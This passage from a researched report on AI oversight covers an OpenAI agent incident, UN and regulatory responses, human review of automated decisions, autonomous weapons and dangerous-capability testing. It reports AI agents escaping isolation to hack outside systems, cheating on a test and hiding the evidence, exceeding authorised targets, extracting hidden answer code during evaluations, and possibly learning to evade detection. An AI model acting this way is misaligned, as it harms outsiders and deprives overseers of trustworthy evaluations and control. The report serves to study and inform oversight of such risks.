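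Outside investigations have been only a partial remedy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* stresses that METR agreed to a brief review of specific questions, not a full search for root causes. METR also had no access to the main model and worked from incomplete logs. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found these limits more alarming than the attack.

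### The UN panel's reading

The UN scientific panel published a brief on the Hugging Face incident on 21 September. In the UN announcement, Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said researchers had long warned that people might lose control of an AI system under three conditions: the system has a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and nothing in its environment prevents it from doing so. He said all three came together that summer in a real system.

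The goal was to cheat on the test and hide the evidence. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's explanation of why this differs from an ordinary error. Greater competence usually helps a system that gives wrong answers because it lacks knowledge or skill, but it can make matters worse if the system's actions consistently serve an outcome that its users do not want. According to the brief, the environment's "network isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and response" all failed at the same time.

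A summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control and warns that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. Estimating a probability would require a reasonably complete record of incidents and near misses, and the panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough of them to identify every pattern. The brief draws largely on what the two companies disclosed and on METR's review, so it has the same gaps as those sources. It describes methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments, without recommending any.

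### Were these ordinary security lapses?

Many security specialists think OpenAI simply ran dangerous software carelessly. The UN panel accepts much of this view and calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation". OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards, and it reported that the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Recorded Future found that the techniques were largely familiar from human-led attacks.

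Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the words "rogue" and "loss of human control". Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes her argument that people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward function, in a system that OpenAI had directed to score well at hacking and given the access to do it. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* also finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but still finds reason for concern.

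Khlaaf's point applies well to the July attack but poorly to the spreadsheet and skin medicine cases, because nobody had asked those agents to hack anything. A system also doesn't need volition to have a misaligned goal in the panel's sense. Its actions only have to work consistently towards an unwanted result.

The British test is some of the best evidence against a purely technical explanation. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. So confusion about whether the target was real cannot fully explain the attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

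*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a follow-up to the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, takes a position between the two camps. It argues that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and that developers should be liable for what their agents do. But it expects today's methods to fall behind unless developers invest in better ones. This seems right. In early July OpenAI closed the security holes it had found, as a competent security team does after a break-in, but agents found another way out within a day of the tests resuming. Better isolation, rather than repairs to one hole at a time, would have helped a great deal.

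### Rules that begin at release

On both readings, the harm happened during training and testing, which is a problem for regulators because many AI rules apply only once a developer puts a model on the market. Those rules rest on the assumption that the danger begins when strangers can use the model. This is reasonable for criminal misuse, since criminals need to be able to use the model first, but an agent with internet access can harm outsiders while the developer is still its only user.

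The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models seem not to have covered the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because the Act's definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The duties did apply to the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, but it played a smaller part and was running in a test configuration that customers could not buy.

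The gap was more conspicuous because the European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's first disclosure. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes an association of small technology firms that called Europe's response to the incident "silent". Having these powers earlier would probably not have helped much with a model that was outside the Act's definition.

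Laws against hacking apply whether or not a product is on sale, but they usually depend on what a person intended, and OpenAI intended its agent to look up statistics. The regulation of biological laboratories is a closer model. Governments regulate how a laboratory handles dangerous microbes, as well as the vaccines it sells, because an accident during research can infect people who are not its customers. An equivalent rule for AI would apply from the start of training, or whenever a developer runs a capable agent that might reach outside systems. It would have covered every OpenAI case described here, but also many harmless experiments.

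## Can people still oversee decisions made by automated pipelines?

The OpenAI staff who saw the June 2026 alert could have stopped the hacking test, but they let it continue. A person who can intervene may still lack what they need to do it well. For example, a bank employee who reviews loan refusals needs to see the applicant's records, the score and the reasons for it. She must be able to recognise a bad refusal, which includes knowing the model's usual mistakes. She also needs the authority to reverse it without her manager complaining about delays, and enough time for each case. If any of these is missing, the others are of little use. Reed and colleagues make the firm responsible for preventing rubber-stamping, through training and the way it organises the work.

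### What Article 14 demands

The EU has written much of this into law for "high-risk" AI systems, which include those that score credit, screen job applicants or decide who gets public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the rule. Developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, and the people assigned to do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
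- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

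Another article of the Act requires the organisation using the system to give its overseers competence, training, authority and "necessary support". Neither article mentions how much time overseers should have, so a developer could provide everything on the list and still sell the system to an office whose staff have thirty seconds to review each case.

As of December 2026, no company has to comply with Article 14. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed it without changing its wording. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

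The GDPR gives Europeans some protection in the meantime by restricting significant decisions that organisations make about people solely by automated means. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the restriction just by having an employee give final approval.

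Nobody has settled how an inspector would check that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of methods, from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that there is a stop button, but finding out whether reviewers would press it requires planting known errors among their cases and counting how many they catch.

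### How people respond to a machine's advice

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and the others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, against 97% for students without an aid. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate instruments contradicted it.

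Professionals make the same mistake as students. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast scans using suggested grades that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestions were right, the least experienced radiologists graded 80% of scans correctly and the most experienced 82%. When the suggestions were wrong, those figures fell to 20% and 46%.

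Experience helped considerably, but even the experts were wrong more than half the time when the machine was wrong. The researchers also used far more wrong suggestions than a good product would make. The results therefore probably overstate how well reviewers would catch errors in such a product, because people who almost never see an error tend to stop looking for one. Article 14's duty to keep overseers "aware" of automation bias seems a weak safeguard against effects of this size.

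### How many decisions can a fixed staff check?

Suppose a council's benefits pipeline issues 400 decisions an hour. The council employs five caseworkers to review them, and checking one properly takes six minutes. The share they can examine is

(staff × 60) ÷ (minutes per check × decisions per hour) = (5 × 60) ÷ (6 × 400) = 12.5%.

The council would need 40 caseworkers to check everything. If it requires its existing five to sign off every decision, they will have 45 seconds for each decision.

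| Decisions an hour | Share that five people can check properly | Time per case if they must sign them all |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 6 minutes |
| 400 | 12.5% | 45 seconds |
| 800 | 6.25% | 22.5 seconds |
| 4,000 | 1.25% | 4.5 seconds |

In every row of the table, a council that requires staff to sign every decision can truthfully report that a human reviews 100% of its decisions.

Software firms have met this problem early. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. This is encouraging, though a company only reverses the faults that somebody notices. Programmers also have automatic tests that catch a lot of bad code before anyone reads it, and they can often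 undo a faulty change in minutes. Caseworkers have no such tests for an accusation of fraud, and they can't quickly undo the harm it does to a family.

### The Dutch childcare benefits case

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a childcare allowance from the tax authority. From 2013, the authority used a model trained on past cases to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. The model gave applicants higher scores if they did not have Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the officials received no information about why the model had scored a family as high-risk.

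The authority stopped payments and demanded that parents repay years of allowance, often tens of thousands of euros, sometimes because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

In 2021 the Dutch data protection regulator fined the authority €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the regulator rejected this defence. It was weak on the facts as well as in law, since people had chosen to make nationality one of the model's inputs.

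The model was not the only cause of the harm. Officials read the law as requiring full repayment for minor mistakes, and the highest administrative court upheld that reading until 2019. People reviewed these cases at several stages and mostly confirmed the decisions. An official reviewing a single case could not see the pattern, because that required comparing the scores of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, which was not a caseworker's job.

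### When every lender and trader follows the rules

A bank can miss a pattern of discrimination even if it checks each of its AI agents carefully. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) prove this with a short lending example in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*. Suppose an agent estimates that two applicants are equally creditworthy, at 70 points each, then subtracts a margin for uncertainty and approves anyone left with 60 or more. An applicant with a long credit history loses 5 points and gets the loan with 65. A recent immigrant with little credit history loses 15 and is refused with 55.

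The bank's check on the agent asks whether applicants with the same final score get the same decision. They always do, so the agent passes even though the bank turns away one group far more often than another that is equally creditworthy. The three researchers, from the AI lab of the bank Santander, propose also monitoring the whole population of decisions. Their indicator compares the actual pattern of outcomes with the expected one, and falls from 1 towards 0 as the two diverge. In a purpose-built simulation, this kind of monitoring gave an earlier warning than waiting for a forbidden outcome to appear, but they have not shown that it works in a real bank.

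The problem is worse between firms, because no firm can see the others' decisions. Suppose ten fund managers each use an agent that has a 5% chance of selling a certain bond on a bad day. If the agents decide independently, the chance that all ten sell on the same bad day is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If all ten run on the same model and read the same news in the same way, that chance could be as high as 5%, or one bad day in twenty. Each firm's risk officer sees the same 5% in both cases. When all ten sell, the price collapses and may set off more selling, even though no firm has colluded or broken a rule.

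It is uncertain whether AI agents would behave like this. Hansen and Lee, two economists in the US Federal Reserve System, repeated classic experiments on herd behaviour with language models in place of people. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025) reports that the models relied more on their own private information than people do and were less inclined to follow the crowd, although instructions to maximise profit could make them herd. This is reassuring about bubbles, but less so about ten copies of one model, which don't need to imitate each other to reach the same conclusion from the same data.

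The British parliament's Treasury Committee recommended in January 2026 that the Bank of England and the financial regulator run stress tests specifically for AI. The Bank could model these on an exercise it ran in 2023 and 2024, when it asked about 50 financial firms how they would respond to the same market shock, then combined their answers to see how the firms' reactions would affect one another. An AI version could give one scenario to the AI agents the firms use and add up the orders they place. Because an agent may act differently on a second run, the Bank would need to repeat the test many times.

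### What "human control" means for weapons

Military targeting leaves people the least time for review. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, from interviews with intelligence officers, that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army denied this account and said analysts had to examine each target independently. In the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian report that draws on The Guardian. That is about one every 86 seconds, though planners may have chosen many of the targets well in advance.

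The AI Act does not cover military systems. The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's group of governmental experts, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. This description excludes software that proposes targets for an officer to approve, however briefly the officer looks at them.

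Almost every government says it wants human control, but they disagree about what that means. A transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records a dispute over a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this contradicts autonomy and can't work in air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. In its view, people must control the weapon's *effects* in each specific attack, so they must be able to anticipate and limit them.

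Under the 2025 draft, commanders would restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself. The weapon could not significantly change its own mission, and either someone would be able to deactivate it in time or it would disable itself. A person would also have to assess whether the attack was legal. These measures, except deactivation, happen largely before launch, so they are feasible even when the fighting is too fast for anyone to follow.

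The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) goes further and proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, since a machine may not recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. It would also restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would rule out targets like a civilian bus, which is a lawful target while it carries troops in the morning but may be full of civilians again by the afternoon.

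The experts' final report, adopted by consensus on 4 September, says that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what Russia, the United States and others had weakened or removed, including all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These cuts matter a great deal if control means control of effects, because nobody can limit effects they can't predict. The group's chair pointed out that the report still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects. Türkiye stated for the record, according to a United Nations transcript, that the wording on control creates no new legal standard. Russia wants each state to choose its own methods of control.

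By then 76 states supported negotiating a binding treaty, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a single government can block it. Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" on the last night of the November conference. By 3.30 in the morning, "elaborate" had replaced it and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone. On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement", though she conceded that others might see the glass as half empty.

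### Does the human in the loop mainly take the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system they had little control over fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and that Uber had done too little to keep its drivers from growing complacent. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge Uber.

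Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't do the overseeing these policies expect of them, and that their presence makes it easier for governments to adopt bad systems. UN secretary-general António Guterres warns against letting AI become "a convenient alibi" for avoiding accountability, in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). An organisation can blame the computer for a decision and also blame the human reviewer for not stopping it.

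Green's criticism is strongest where a reviewer has to approve everything, and weaker where an organisation designs the review around what people can do. In a Swedish trial of 80,000 women, which Lång and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2023, AI was used to decide how much attention each breast scan needed. Two radiologists read the riskiest scans and only one read the rest, instead of two reading every scan as usual. This cut the radiologists' reading by 44%, and they found at least as many cancers as with the usual method. The order of work also matters. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that those who had to decide for themselves before seeing the machine's answer followed its mistakes less often than those who got an explanation with it. They also liked that arrangement less, so an employer under pressure may well drop it.

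Caseworkers can also use their limited time to check a random sample. The council's five caseworkers can properly check 350 of the day's 2,800 decisions in seven hours. If 2% of all decisions are wrong and the caseworkers recognise only half of the errors they see, they have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.99³⁵⁰) of finding at least one error on the first day and learning that something is wrong with the pipeline. But they would catch only three or four of the day's 56 wrong decisions, and the other families would still get the wrong letter. The council should also compare outcomes between groups, because caseworkers checking a day's sample would usually miss a fault that affects one decision in a thousand.

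Sampling suits decisions that the council can correct later. Where it can't, as with a fraud accusation that cuts off a family's income, it is safer to slow the pipeline to the speed of the people checking it, even though that gives up much of the saving.

Once reviewers find a fault, someone has to be able to stop the system, but stopping is not always safe. The council can freeze fraud accusations without much harm, but if it freezes all payments, people can't pay their rent. An air-defence crew that switches off its system during an attack is left undefended. When stopping is unsafe, people have to do most of the oversight before the system starts, by limiting what it may do and for how long.

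## How are frontier models tested for dangerous capabilities?

People can set sensible limits on a system in advance only if they know what it can do. Developers, government institutes and private firms try to find out with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm.

### The steps of an evaluation

Testers begin by describing how a model could cause harm, so that they know which abilities matter. A high score on a biology exam, for example, is worrying only if a lack of knowledge stops people from making weapons. METR considered three routes to harm when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. The model might speed up AI research more than tenfold, copy itself and keep running outside human control, or sabotage the tests meant to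 catch it.

Researchers choose tasks that represent the hardest steps in causing harm. The easier steps matter less, because an attacker who can't complete the hard ones will fail anyway. Researchers can't responsibly test whether a model helps people make a dangerous virus, but they can test whether it helps people make a harmless one that requires similar skills.

The next step is elicitation, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. METR's staff connect the model to a "scaffold", software that gives it tools and manages its work step by step, and try it on a small set of practice tasks. If it fails for reasons unrelated to its ability, they adjust the setup. They then run it six times on each task in a larger, separate set, for a total of about 1,000 runs. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated and check that it had a large enough budget.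 The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

A score also needs a human comparison. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the same tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person finishes a task in two hours and another in eight, it counts as a four-hour task (√(2 × 8) = 4).

The last step is to judge what the score implies, since no formula can settle it. A success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure only shows that it didn't do it with those tools and that budget, so it is easier to show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. Under its framework, OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, for instance, the model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it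 could not rule out this level, which is a weaker claim than saying the model had reached it.

### Ability, inclination, safeguards and help

Evaluations differ in what they measure:

- *Tests of ability* measure what a model can do when it tries, usually with its safeguards off.
- *Tests of inclination* measure what a model does when nobody has told it to misbehave. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it is authorised to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.
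- *Tests of safeguards* measure how hard it is to get forbidden help from a model. Testers play the attacker and look for wordings that get past its refusals. For models whose weights are public, they may also retrain a copy to see whether its safeguards survive.
- *Uplift trials* measure how much a model helps a person. Some people attempt a task with the model and others without it, and researchers compare the two groups.

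A model can look safe on one kind of test and alarming on another. GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised target every time in OpenAI's test, but it is also one of the most capable models at hacking tested so far. If a criminal got around its safeguards, its hacking ability would matter more than its record of staying within the authorised target.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public uplift trial in biology took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that screen for dangerous requests.

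The participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions for the experiments. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62,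 so the models might have reduced people's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its headline result is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, but the pooled estimate is fairly good evidence that these models did not make novices several times more successful.

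This is still surprising because the same models did so well on written biology tests. Part of the explanation is probably that laboratory work depends on manual skills that are easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. The models also often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a novice may not notice such mistakes. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less.

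Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. A real attempt would be harder in that the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But a determined person could work for longer than eight weeks and would now have much better models. Physical trials are also slow. This one ended in August 2025, and the developers had released newer models by the time the paper appeared in February 2026.

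### A simulated company network

Testing a model's hacking ability takes less time because it requires no human participants. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks for a model to break into. One, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32. It did so in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

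AISI then built a much harder range, called Zero Energy, with help from a security company and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It has stronger defences and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberately planted weaknesses. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) that two had done so. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the typical times.

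| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, but it might sometimes fail under the same conditions. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of twelve successes in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is still far too large to be luck.

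Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network's computers had automatic protection, but there was no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had this advantage too, in which case it cannot fully explain the results. But the error meant that AISI did not properly test whether the models could get in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

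The lack of human help and internet access also held the models back, and AISI thinks better tools or a larger budget could improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, though an attacker with a model might be more dangerous than either alone.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, who said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he pointed out that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. These caveats therefore offer little reassurance to a firm that runs outdated software and doesn't monitor its network at night.

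### How long a task can an agent complete?

The best-known measure of task length is METR's "time horizon", the length at which an agent has a given chance of success, usually 50%. To calculate it, METR fits a curve to the agent's results on tasks of different lengths. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β),

where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the agent has a 50% chance at a 12-hour task and an 80% chance at a three-hour task.

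The time horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long an agent works. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

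*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, from about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from five to 66 hours. To find the limit of a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it is running out of them. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, only 31 took eight hours or more. It had timed people on just five of those, and the other lengths were estimates. METR now warns that values above 16 hours from this collection are unreliable.

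Cheating makes the number even less certain. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The result depends mainly on how METR counts these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
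| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research.

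Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 fell within that easier range. Fithian found that the relationship between task length and difficulty is nearly steady for longer tasks, so this is less of a problem for recent models.

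METR's tasks also have clearer instructions than most jobs, and a computer can check most of the answers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. A 50% time horizon on that work would be only a few hours, while METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, is 11 hours.

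METR responded in November with longer, more open-ended tasks. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the abilities needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. People also judged philosophical arguments better than the models did. Tasks like these are closer to real research, but human judges have to score them, which is slower and leaves more room for disagreement.

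### Who does the testing, and what they get to see

Developers do most of the testing and have the fullest access, including to models they have not disclosed. They also rate the results themselves. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, OpenAI classed its new models as "High" for hacking and for biological and chemical risk, but below that level for the ability to improve AI.

Government institutes can test models with safeguards off, as AISI did with Zero Energy. AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems within about two years of its creation in 2023. Private evaluators do similar work for developers, often with their own tests. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

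METR has been unusually open about the terms of its work. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited written reasoning, and answers to a risk questionnaire. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information, so METR advises the public not to treat its work as formal oversight.

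METR's main complaint is that outsiders can learn too little from testing a finished model. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice something worse. A later model that misbehaves less might be better aligned, or it may have learned in training to avoid detection. METR says outsiders can't tell which without deep access to the developer's internal systems. It lacked such access in the Hugging Face investigation too.

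Anthropic has since given METR more access. Over 11 weeks, METR investigated how much AI speeds up the company's research, and examined data on three models that Anthropic had trained but not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Data on public models alone would have given a lower figure. However, Anthropic redacted parts of the report before publication, so other experts can't check all of the evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR as saying that the redacted parts included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk.

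### Making results comparable

A government comparing these reports would have trouble ranking the models. GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's network in every completed run but failed most of Irregular's hard challenges. These results don't conflict, because the tasks were different, but neither result means much without a description of the test. To compare them, a reader needs at least the version of the model, whether its safeguards were on, its tools and budget, the number of attempts, and the rule for counting cheating.

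Government institutes collaborate on testing through a network founded in November 2024 and now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In joint exercises, several institutes test the same models and compare their methods. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, they mainly studied how to run such tests and did not aim to rank the models. These exercises are useful preparation for a common standard, but they don't oblige developers to submit models or institutes to adopt each other's tests.

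The 2026 Singapore Consensus has broader backing. It came out of a meeting in May and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, as well as from the British, Japanese and Korean institutes. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, set out what the contributors think researchers should work on. For testing, the list includes:

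- harder hacking tests that keep pace with new models
- more uplift studies in biology and chemistry, with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk
- agent benchmarks that better predict reliability in real use
- evaluations that still work when a model can recognise a test.

The agreement between American and Chinese developers on this list is notable because they compete fiercely. Casper and Mindermann argue that research on managing AI's risks is often in the interest of rivals, at least where it doesn't touch sensitive intellectual property. That exception could be a problem when testing for hacking and biology capabilities, because the most informative tests would also show an attacker what to try. Institutes may have to compare results in those fields without publishing the tasks, which would mean trusting one another's scoring or giving each other secure access to the tests.

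## How well do test results predict what a released system will do?

Even if every institute used the same test, each report would only describe what one model did in a limited number of runs. Governments want to predict what the developer's next model will be able to do, the most anyone could get the current model to do, and what the current model will do when millions of people use it. Each prediction needs different evidence, and a test that is useful for one may be nearly worthless for another.

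### Forecasting the next model

Developers can forecast one number very well. This is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted the formula

L = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28,

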